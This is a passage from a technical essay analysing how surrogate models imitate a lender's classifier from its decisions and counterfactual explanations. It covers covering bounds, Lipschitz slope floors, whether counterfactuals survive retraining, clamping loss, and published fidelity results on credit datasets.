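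(γ_m̃ δ + η)/s = (γ_m̃/s)δ + η/s.

Making the whole surrogate flatter reduces γ_m̃ and s together, so the first term stays the same and the second grows. The first term is small when the surrogate is about equally steep everywhere and the counterfactuals are close together.

If all the matches are exact, every point of the target's boundary is within δ of the surrogate's boundary, however flat the surrogate is. But the surrogate can still have extra pieces of boundary far from the target's, such as the edge of the island of refusals around (0.8, 0.8).

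### What bends add

In a ReLU network, the slope at a boundary point holds only up to the next region border. For example, the surrogate with logit

4x₂ − 1.8 + 3.96 ReLU(0.46 − x₂)

is identical to the steep one in the table for x₂ ≥ 0.46. Its slope at the target's boundary suggests that its own boundary is at x₂ = 0.45. But at x₂ = 0.46 the slope of the logit drops from 4 to 0.04, and the logit is still positive at x₂ = 0. This surrogate approves everyone in the left half.

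A lower limit on the length of the slope in every region isn't enough either. The logit 4|x₂ − 0.475| + 0.1 has a slope of length 4 on both sides of x₂ = 0.475, and its deviation on the target's boundary is again 0.05. But the two slopes point in opposite directions, so the logit falls to 0.1 and then rises without reaching zero.

We need a positive lower bound on the logit's slope in a fixed direction. If the logit rises by at least s per unit of distance along that direction in every region, it can't stop rising or start falling before it reaches the boundary. Both regions of the two-region network have a coefficient of 4 for x₂, so the slope in the x₂ direction is at least 4 throughout the square. ExLipBaB, the branch-and-bound method for Lipschitz constants, already computes a range for each coefficient. If the lower end of a range is positive, it is a lower bound of this kind.

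### Counterfactuals in retrained models

Retraining is a natural test of the margin condition. When a lender retrains a model, the new model's outputs are usually similar to the old one's, but an applicant who has followed a counterfactual is likely to have a very small margin.

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained 100 more networks, each with one training record removed, and another 100, each with a new random seed. They then checked how many counterfactuals the new networks no longer classified as desired. These are the results for three credit datasets, using counterfactuals chosen for small Euclidean distance.

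| Dataset | Failures, one record removed | Failures, new seed | Failures, new seed, after Stable Neighbor Search | Average distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36% | 56% | 6% | 4.49, 6.23 |
| HELOC | 55% | 61% | 0% | 0.11, 1.71 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 27% | 72% | 4% | 2.65, 4.68 |

Earlier work had suggested choosing counterfactuals farther from the applicant. This helps in a linear model, because going farther past the only boundary always increases the distance to it. Black and colleagues prove that it can fail in a network with one hidden layer, where moving away from one piece of the boundary can bring a point closer to another. With the same island, (0.72, 0.72) is farther than (0.65, 0.65) from an applicant at (0.4, 0.4), but it is only 0.08 from the nearest boundary, compared with 0.18 for (0.65, 0.65). In the experiments, the counterfactual's distance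 from the applicant explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates.

Black and colleagues recommend looking for points with high outputs and a low local Lipschitz constant. Their supporting theorem applies only to changes in the output layer's weights. It bounds the change in the average gradient around the counterfactual, and the bound is proportional to K, the local Lipschitz constant of the layers before the output. As they acknowledge, this doesn't directly bound the failure rate.

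If the output weights change by a vector of length at most Δ, the difference between the old and new logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most ΔK. If the two logits are equal at some input a distance r from the counterfactual, they differ by at most ΔKr at the counterfactual itself. The counterfactual therefore still works if its original logit is greater than ΔKr, a condition that is easier to meet when K is low or the original logit is high.

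A low slope is therefore useful when the output is high but risky when the output is near 0.5. If the output is 0.9 and the slope is at most 0.5, the boundary is at least 0.8 away. If the output is 0.51, a tiny change in the model can reverse the decision, and the flatter the model, the more neighbouring applicants the change affects. Stable Neighbor Search considers both output and slope. It starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches nearby for the point with the highest average output along the line from that point to the all-zero input.

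### The Stability measure

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, put the same two ingredients into a formula. They draw k random points xᵢ around a counterfactual x from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each feature, and define its Stability as

R(x) = (1/k) · Σ (m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖).

Here γ is a Lipschitz constant that holds for the current model and every possible new one. If M is the new model and γ_m is the old one's constant, their theorem says that

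P(M(x) ≥ R(x) − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε²/(8(γ + γ_m)²σ²)).

A counterfactual with R(x) − ε ≥ 0.5 therefore remains valid with at least this probability. In the proof, the Lipschitz inequality gives M(x) ≥ M(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖ for each sampled point xᵢ. The proof then averages over these points and replaces the new model's average output with the old model's, allowing an error of ε.

The theorem assumes that the new model's expected output at every input equals the old model's output, and that the variance of the new model's output is small where there are data. It also assumes that, over the whole neighbourhood of x, the new model's average output differs from the old one's by less than ε/2. The result depends heavily on this last assumption, because sampling more points (increasing k) shrinks the exponential term but doesn't make the two models any more alike.

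In the two-region example, take σ = 0.1, k = 1,000 and γ = 1.41. The counterfactual (0.25, 0.75) has an output of 0.731 and a Stability of about 0.547. With ε = 0.047, the theorem guarantees that this counterfactual is valid with a probability of about 97%, provided that the average outputs around it differ by less than about 0.023. The closest counterfactual, (0.25, 0.5), has a Stability of only 0.32, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its validity.

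With many features, the penalty can make the guarantee unattainable. The average distance to a sampled point is about σ√d, which is 0.5 for 25 features and the experiments' σ of 0.1. If γ is 1, Stability is then at most about 0.5, even if the model outputs 1 everywhere.

Because γ is often unknown, Hamman and colleagues replace the penalty γ‖x − xᵢ‖ with |m(x) − m(xᵢ)| in practice. This is never larger than the original penalty, so the relaxed score is never lower than the original and the theorem doesn't carry over to it. It nevertheless worked well when they moved counterfactuals uphill on the relaxed score until it passed a threshold. The table shows the average Euclidean distance and the share of counterfactuals that remained valid in 50 networks retrained from new starting weights. (CTG is a dataset of fetal heart recordings.)

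| Dataset | Closest counterfactual | Relaxed Stability | Stable Neighbor Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.11, 13.5% | 0.29, 98.5% | 0.31, 97.9% |
| German Credit | 0.48, 26.6% | 1.20, 99.2% | 1.44, 99.9% |
| CTG | 0.08, 19.7% | 0.42, 100% | 1.07, 100% |

The closest counterfactuals succeeded much less than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the expected new output equals the old one. This is probably because the search picks the place where the original model's boundary comes nearest to the applicant, and in most retrained models the boundary will be farther from the applicant there.

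The paper also proves that someone could deliberately invalidate any counterfactual by altering the model only around that point. Limiting the new model's slope restricts this, because reversing a confident approval then requires lowering the outputs over a wider area.

More recent methods also keep counterfactuals away from the boundary. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires a minimum average probability across an ensemble of models. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) looks for points deep in the desired region and derives a guarantee for a given size of model change.

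### Where retrained models disagree

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured output differences and changed decisions for the same pairs of models. They used four tabular datasets, and most of the networks had two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. These are the averages for five of their eight kinds of model change.

| Change | Average difference in probability | Changed decisions |
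|---|---|---|
| Random label flips in 1–10% of the training data | 0.045 | 3.69% |
| Resampled training data | 0.039 | 4.92% |
| New starting weights | 0.036 | 4.57% |
| Additional training data | 0.017 | 2.18% |
| Small random changes to the weights | 0.007 | 0.95% |

Flipping labels changed the outputs most but changed fewer decisions than resampling or new starting weights. We would expect this if label flipping mainly pulls probabilities towards 0.5. When 10% of labels flip at random, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, but 0.5 stays at 0.5.

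Averaged over all eight kinds of change, about 3% of decisions on test records changed. But 32% to 48% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method stopped working, depending on the dataset. A surrogate with 97% fidelity on ordinary applicants could similarly be wrong about a large share of those who have just reached the boundary.

Changes in decisions can also be common among ordinary inputs. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained classifiers on resampled data for nine chemistry benchmarks. Pairs of retrained models differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they predicted different labels for 8.0% to 21.8% of the test inputs. The 10% of predictions with the highest entropy, which for two classes are the ones closest to 0.5, accounted for 21% to 47% of these differences.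 High-entropy predictions were therefore more likely to differ between models, but most differences occurred among the other 90%.

When the models differ only by rounding error, the disagreements stay much closer to the boundary. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, kept the weights of text classifiers fixed and varied how the computer ran them. Numerical changes alone, such as lower precision, altered labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied. In models that number each word by its position in the padded text, changing the amount of padding before the text in effect changed the input, and this altered labels over a wide range of confidence.

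How quickly the risk falls as the margin grows also depends on the data. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) considers all models that perform almost as well as the best one and calculates how often they would give a person a different decision. The relationship between this frequency and the person's true probability differed between datasets, so a margin that is safe for one dataset may not be safe for another.

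### Checking a particular pair

To settle the question for a particular surrogate, an auditor needs a margin band, a count of the applicants inside it and a slope floor for each model. The band consists of the inputs where the surrogate's logit is no further from zero than the certified limit. For the linear surrogate, this limit is 0.5 and the band fills 25% of the square, so it would contain about 50 of 200 uniformly random applicants. By running the target on those 50, the auditor would find about 12 disagreements and know the exact fidelity for all 200. If the applicants cluster around the boundary, the band may contain most of them, and the certified limit then saves little work.

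The bound from the slope floors also applies to applicants who aren't on the list. Both logits rise by 4 per unit of x₂, and they differ by at most 0.5, so each boundary is within 0.5/4 = 0.125 of the other in that direction. This bound equals the Hausdorff distance found earlier, whereas the theorem based on counterfactual pairs gave 0.554. Both floors are necessary because the surrogate's floor ensures that its boundary comes near every point of the target's, while the target's floor ensures that the surrogate has no extra pieces of boundary far from the target's.

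The band must also be around the threshold the lender uses. Kim replaced image classifiers with sparser ones of similar accuracy, in a system that sent the least confident 10% or so of predictions to a human reviewer. In the cases with the smallest accuracy gaps, 7% to 10% of the decisions to accept or review a prediction changed. Kim also proves that two models can agree on every label and still differ on any share of these decisions. For example, if the lender raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the surrogate whose logit is ten times the target's approves everyone whose target probability is between about 0.52 and 0.70, while the target refuses them all.

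## Can counterfactuals cover the boundary and be matched in practice?

The covering bound is useful only if the counterfactuals come close to every part of the target's boundary and the surrogate matches the target at each counterfactual. A few well-placed counterfactuals can cover the boundary closely when inputs have two features, but a hundred million would be too few when they have ten. Matching is more practical, but the best-known training method for it enforces a weaker condition than the bound assumes.

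### How many counterfactuals a cover takes

The cell-probability theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that n random queries produce a counterfactual in every cell the boundary crosses. If there are k = 20 such cells and v* = 0.01, so that each query has at least a 1% chance of producing a counterfactual in any particular cell, the bound is 1 − 20(0.99)^n. It reaches 95% after 597 queries, whereas ideally placed queries would need only 20.

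Raising the probability to 99% takes relatively few extra queries, for a total of 757. Cells that are harder to reach require many more. If v* were 0.005, a probability of 95% would take 1,196 queries. In general, the number of queries is about ln(k/p)/v*, where p is the acceptable probability of failure.

With more features, k itself becomes very large. Suppose the two models' Lipschitz constants sum to 2 and the deviation should be at most 0.1. The theorem's bound is then 2√d ε, so the cells must have sides of at most 0.05/√d, or 0.016 for ten features. A flat boundary parallel to one side of the input cube has a (d − 1)-dimensional area of 1 and crosses about (1/ε)^(d−1) cells.

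The corollary is less demanding and requires a δ-cover with δ = 0.05. If the surrogate's constant is 1 and the counterfactuals lie exactly on the boundary, the target's constant drops out and δ = 0.1 is enough. Dividing the boundary's area by the area that one point can cover gives a lower bound on the number of points needed.

| Features | Cell side | Boundary cells | Points needed for δ = 0.05 | Points needed for δ = 0.1 |
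|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.035 | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 1,200 | at least 128 | at least 32 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 4 million | at least 32,000 | at least 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 1.6 × 10^16 | at least 1.6 × 10^11 | at least 3 × 10^8 |

With ten features, dropping the target's constant and using the corollary together reduce the number of counterfactuals required by a factor of about 50 million. That still leaves 300 million, which a lender that refused a million applicants a year would take 300 years to issue. Halving the permitted deviation would multiply the number required by 2^9, or 512.

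These figures assume perfect placement. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, analyzed random placement on spheres and other smooth surfaces. If N random points lie on a surface of dimension D, the largest distance from any place on the surface to its nearest point is, on average, proportional to (log N/N)^(1/D). With the best possible placement, that distance is proportional to N^(−1/D), according to *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* (2016). On a closed curve of length 1, for example, the largest distance averages about 0.026 for 100 random points and is 0.005 for 100 evenly spaced points.

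Random placement therefore takes roughly ln N times as many points for the same δ. For the boundary with ten features, this would raise the number of points from 300 million to about 7 billion. This estimate is rough because a ReLU network's boundary has bends and edges, and closest counterfactuals are not spread evenly over it.

### Bends that refused applicants rarely reach

Some parts of a boundary contain the nearest boundary point for very few refused applicants. In the two-region example, the faces meet at (0.5, 0.5), where the refused region has an angle of 135 degrees. A refused applicant near this bend receives a counterfactual on the closer face, so the line bisecting the angle separates applicants with counterfactuals on one face from those with counterfactuals on the other.

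For either face, the refused applicants whose closest counterfactual lies on the first stretch of length s from the bend fill a right triangle with base s and height s · tan 67.5°, or 2.41s. The triangle's area is about 1.2s² for s up to about 0.2. For a stretch of the same length in the middle of the left face, the corresponding applicants fill a strip 0.5 high, with area 0.5s.

If s is 0.05, these areas are 0.003 and 0.025. Getting at least one counterfactual in a stretch with 95% probability takes about 990 random queries for the stretch beside the bend and 118 for the one in the middle. The difference grows as the cover becomes finer, because halving s divides the first area by four and the second only by two. The stretch at the boundary's end, (1, 0), takes about 2,400 queries because it is reached from an area of only s²/2.

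Counterfactuals for approved applicants would solve the problem at the bend. The approved region has an angle of 225 degrees there, and the bend is the nearest boundary point for every approved applicant in the wedge between the two faces' perpendiculars. The wedge fills 12.5% of the square, so at least one of 23 random queries would return the bend with a probability of over 95%. But lenders rarely provide counterfactuals to approved applicants. Counterfactuals for refused applicants alone cover a corner well if the approved region juts into the refused region, but poorly if the refused region juts into the approved one, as it does here. A surrogate that rounds off the second kind of corner therefore has the fewest counterfactuals where it needs correcting.

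Real applicants don't fill the input cube uniformly. Covering the boundary can be easier if they vary in only a few ways, because only a small part of the boundary then matters to them, but it can be harder if an important stretch has no applicants nearby. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar accuracy differ substantially in their counterfactuals, depending on how close the boundary is and whether there are data around it. Changing only the classifier head, the last part of the network, altered the counterfactuals while accuracy stayed much the same. So a set of applicants that covers one lender's boundary may leave large gaps in another's, even if the two models are equally accurate.

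### Why ordinary labels shift the boundary

After the counterfactuals are collected, the surrogate has to match the target at them. The simplest approach is to add each counterfactual to the training data as an ordinary approved applicant. Aïvodji and colleagues did this and saw balanced training data as an advantage, since each query comes with a counterfactual from the opposite class.

The classes may be equal in size, but they lie at very different distances from the boundary. Suppose a refused applicant at (0.25, 0.1) in the two-region example receives the counterfactual (0.25, 0.5). A surrogate trained to separate these two points as confidently as possible puts its boundary halfway between them, at x₂ = 0.3, although the counterfactual is on the true boundary. It would then approve everyone on the left with x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, all of whom the target refuses.

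Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, call this decision boundary shift. They point out that the shift also makes the surrogate unstable, because the position of its boundary depends on which applicants are in the sample. If the refused applicant had been at (0.25, 0.4), the surrogate's boundary would have been at 0.45. With few queries, this variation doesn't average out.

To fix this, they submit the counterfactual as a new query and ask for its counterfactual, which lies just on the refused side. They then train the surrogate on these pairs, without the original applicant. For a linear model, one pair is enough to recover the boundary without any training. If the provider stops at the same confidence in both directions, the two points are equally far from the boundary on opposite sides, so it passes through their midpoint, perpendicular to the line joining them.

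In the left half of the two-region example, a provider that stops at a probability of about 0.55 would return (0.25, 0.55) and then, when queried with that point, (0.25, 0.45). Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.5), which is on the boundary. Unlike the methods for a single counterfactual, this calculation doesn't require knowing the provider's margin, because the margin cancels. Wang and colleagues describe extending their proof to nonlinear models as an unsolved problem, but in their experiments pairs also reduced the number of queries needed for high agreement with neural networks.

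They also considered whether the shift would be smaller if counterfactuals had to reach a higher probability, which would move them away from the boundary. They argue that this helps little, because the counterfactuals would still be close to it. As training continues, a network assigns high probabilities to more and more of its training examples, so its output rises steeply near the boundary and then flattens out. This steepness loosens the covering bound because it raises the target's Lipschitz constant, which is at least 20 if the output rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over a distance of 0.02.

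Wang and colleagues' method is also unavailable where counterfactuals are one-sided, since the second query in each pair is about an approved applicant.

### The clamping loss

Dissanayake and Dutta proposed a different remedy that works with one-sided counterfactuals. Ordinary applicants keep the usual loss, but a counterfactual to which the surrogate gives the output p contributes

−½ ln(4p(1 − p)) if p < 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

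The first expression is the cross-entropy for a label of 0.5, minus its minimum. At p = 0.3 it is 0.09, compared with a loss of −ln 0.3, or 1.20, if the point were labelled as approved. At p = 0.5 it is zero, compared with 0.69. Training with an ordinary label therefore keeps raising the output at the counterfactual towards 1, while the clamping loss stops raising it once the surrogate approves the point.

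The left half of the two-region example shows the effect. Suppose the surrogate's logit is 4(x₂ − b), which has the same slope as the target's, and b minimises the total loss. The surrogate's boundary is at x₂ = b, and the correct value of b is 0.5.

| Refused applicant | Approved applicant | Counterfactual | b with ordinary labels | b with clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0.1 | x₂ = 0.9 | x₂ = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
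| x₂ = 0.1 | x₂ = 0.6 | x₂ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| x₂ = 0.1 | none | x₂ = 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

When the two applicants are equally far from the boundary, clamping removes the shift completely. When the approved applicant is closer, the shift is smaller than with ordinary labels but doesn't disappear. The surrogate's output at the counterfactual is then 0.65, and the clamping loss is zero because it only enforces m̃(w) ≥ 0.5, while the theorem and its corollary assume m̃(w) = m(w). The difference between m̃(w) and m(w) goes into the mismatch term η, which can be almost 0.5 at a counterfactual on the boundary without any penalty.

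Half of the covering bound survives. If every point x on the target's boundary has a counterfactual w within δ, and the surrogate's output is at least 0.5 at each of them, then

m̃(x) ≥ m̃(w) − γ_m̃ δ ≥ 0.5 − γ_m̃ δ.

The surrogate's output on the target's boundary therefore can't be far too low, but it can be far too high. A surrogate that approves everyone has zero clamping loss. Only the refused applicants in the training data prevent this, and they may be far from the boundary.

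The inequality is still worth using because it holds for every valid counterfactual, including those beyond the boundary, where the target's output may be 0.8 and requiring exactly 0.5 would be wrong. Someone who knows that the counterfactuals lie on the boundary could penalise outputs above 0.5 as well as below it. Doing so in the second row of the table would move b from 0.35 to 0.41.

The last row of the table shows that clamping can make the surrogate less accurate. The counterfactual is well inside the approved region, and no approved applicant limits the refused applicant's influence, which pushes the surrogate's boundary up slightly past the counterfactual. As a result, 35% of the decisions in this half are wrong. With ordinary labels, the boundary ends up halfway between the refused applicant and the counterfactual, which happens to be nearly right.

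### Fidelity in experiments

Dissanayake and Dutta compared clamping with ordinary labels on four tabular datasets. With 400 queries and averaged over 100 repetitions, clamping raised fidelity, the share of decisions that match, on test data from 91% to 94% for Adult Income (US census records) and from 89% to 99% for DCCC (credit card defaults).

Clamping did not always help. When they also tried a deeper surrogate on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, its fidelity on uniformly drawn inputs with 100 queries fell from 94% with ordinary labels to 85% with clamping. Overfitting is a plausible cause. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*, report that clamping worked less well as the surrogate network became more complex, especially with few queries. They also found a much smaller gain on DCCC, from 89% to 91% with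 500 queries, although their targets were logistic regressions.

The other failures involved counterfactuals chosen to be realistic or robust, which tend to lie well inside the favourable region. With counterfactuals from C-CHVAE, which uses a generative model to find realistic ones, clamping reduced fidelity from 85% to 78%. This drop is expected from the last row of the table above.

Zhao and colleagues later tested both approaches as baselines for their method, RECAST. They used 100 refused and 100 approved applicants and did not let the surrogate share the target's feature preprocessing, such as scaling. The table shows the average fidelity over ten repetitions, with counterfactuals chosen to keep changes small.

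| Dataset and target | Ordinary labels | Clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, neural network | 80.1% | 84.3% |
| COMPAS, neural network | 41.5% | 76.5% |
| HELOC, neural network | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| California Housing, neural network | 45.9% | 71.6% |
| Adult Income, logistic regression | 90.9% | 81.6% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.3% | 78.5% |

Clamping usually had the highest fidelity by a wide margin, but its fidelity was far below what Dissanayake and Dutta reported. Zhao and colleagues partly attribute this to the separate preprocessing, which they consider more realistic because outsiders rarely know how a lender prepares its data. Rescaling features by different factors also changes which counterfactual is closest and the size of the gaps between counterfactuals, so a cover in the surrogate's units may not be equally good in the target's.

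With ordinary labels, several fidelities are below 50%, which is worse than tossing a coin. For Housing with a logistic regression as the target, the fidelity was 47.7% and varied by only 0.1 points between repetitions. A surrogate that gave nearly everyone the same decision would produce such a figure, because the target's decisions in this dataset should be split about evenly. If that happened, the boundary had shifted so far that nearly all applicants were on one side of it.

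Clamping does worse in only one case in the table, and the loss function may have little to do with it. Zhao and colleagues always used a network with three hidden layers for clamping, but trained standard classifiers, including logistic regression, for the comparison with ordinary labels. A logistic regression surrogate has an advantage when the target is also a logistic regression.

### Counterfactuals beyond the boundary

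Zhao and colleagues plotted the target's outputs at counterfactuals from several methods and found that many overshot the boundary, with outputs well above 0.5. They attribute this to constraints such as features that cannot change. Some methods overshoot by design. For example, one returns the nearest real record from the approved class, which lies on the boundary only by coincidence.

An example from the paper by Aïvodji and colleagues shows how far a counterfactual can be from the original input. The model predicted that a 33-year-old with no capital gains earned at most $50,000 a year. One of the two counterfactuals required a doctorate and a capital gain of $33,703, and the other a capital gain of $99,985. Probably neither is the smallest change that would have altered the prediction.

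The effect of overshooting depends on the training method. Zhao and colleagues obtained the following fidelities for a neural network trained on Adult Income, using 100 queries.

| Counterfactual method | Ordinary labels | Clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 79.3% | 89.3% |
| DiCE (allows fixed features) | 93.3% | 90.3% |
| ROAR (robust to changes in the model) | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Nearest approved record | 71.2% | 83.5% |
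| C-CHVAE (realistic) | 35.7% | 81.7% |

The result for C-CHVAE is the opposite of Dissanayake and Dutta's. Results also conflict when the counterfactual is the nearest approved record. Clamping did better here, but when the target was a logistic regression, it reached only 51.0% on Adult Income, compared with 78.0% for ordinary labels. The type of counterfactual alone therefore doesn't determine which approach works better. In the calculation above, the outcome also depended on whether there was an approved applicant nearby and how close they were, and both differ between datasets.

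RECAST works without determining where the counterfactuals are. It builds a representative distribution for each of the two classes by mixing that class's applicants with the counterfactuals, then assigns a new input to the class whose distribution is closer. Its fidelity ranged from 91.0% to 92.3% across the five methods. However, its training does not ensure that the surrogate's output equals the target's at any particular point, so there is no guarantee that the covering bound applies.

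Counterfactuals also help less as the amount of ordinary data grows. On Adult Income, a decision tree trained without counterfactuals matched RECAST once there were about 1,000 applicants per class.

### High fidelity without a cover

None of these experiments measured the output deviation on the boundary or the cover radius δ, so they don't test the covering bound. We can still estimate what the bound could have guaranteed for Adult Income, which has 14 features and therefore a 13-dimensional boundary. Even if all 400 queries had returned counterfactuals spread perfectly over a flat boundary of area 1, δ would be at least 0.64. For a surrogate with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound on the deviation would then also be at least 0.64, which is uninformative because the deviation can't exceed 0.5 anyway.

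Yet the surrogates in Dissanayake and Dutta's experiment agreed with the target on 94% of the test records. So either the guarantee is far too pessimistic for these models, or fidelity depends mostly on applicants for whom the boundary's exact position doesn't matter, and probably both are true. Census records occupy a small part of the 14-dimensional cube, and two networks trained on similar data tend to behave similarly between the training points, which a worst-case bound can't account for.

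Zhao and colleagues add that inputs far from the threshold can dominate average fidelity and hide disagreements near it, so they also measured fidelity on the test inputs where the target's output was between 0.45 and 0.55. When they added noise to the inputs, fidelity fell for every method, and the two baselines fell further behind RECAST on these inputs than on the full test set. Fidelity near the threshold is closer to what the bound describes, but it still measures agreement between decisions rather than differences in output.

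Researchers who have both models could easily measure the missing quantities. Repeatedly halving the segment between a refused and an approved test record leads to a point on the target's boundary. The deviation is the surrogate's output at that point minus 0.5. The largest distance from any such point to its nearest counterfactual is a lower bound on δ.

### Are steeper targets harder to imitate?

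One experiment does vary a quantity in the bound. Dissanayake and Dutta trained targets with different amounts of regularisation, which penalises large weights, and measured steepness by the product of the weight matrices' norms. The surrogates had lower fidelity for targets with larger norm products.

We would expect something like this from the covering bound, since it grows with the target's Lipschitz constant. But the norm product, which *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes as potentially "overly conservative", can rank two networks in the wrong order, so the targets with the largest products were not necessarily the steepest, either overall or near the boundary.

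Regularisation changes the shape of the boundary as well as the slope. Suppose it reduces the weight on the first hidden unit of the two-region network from 4 to 0.04. The norm product falls from 5.66 to 4, and the boundary becomes almost straight, dropping by only 0.005 between x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 1. A surrogate with a level boundary at x₂ = 0.5 would agree with this target on 99.9% of the square, compared with about 94% for the linear surrogate of the original network. The new target is less steep, but it is easier to imitate mainly because its boundary is straighter.

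A cleaner experiment would change the target's slope without moving its boundary. Multiplying the target's logit by ten makes its norm product and the Lipschitz constant of its logit ten times larger, but doesn't change its decisions or closest counterfactuals. A surrogate trained on those decisions and counterfactuals would receive the same data as before, so its fidelity could not change. Its output deviation could change considerably, because the new target's outputs would be much closer to 0 or 1 away from the boundary.
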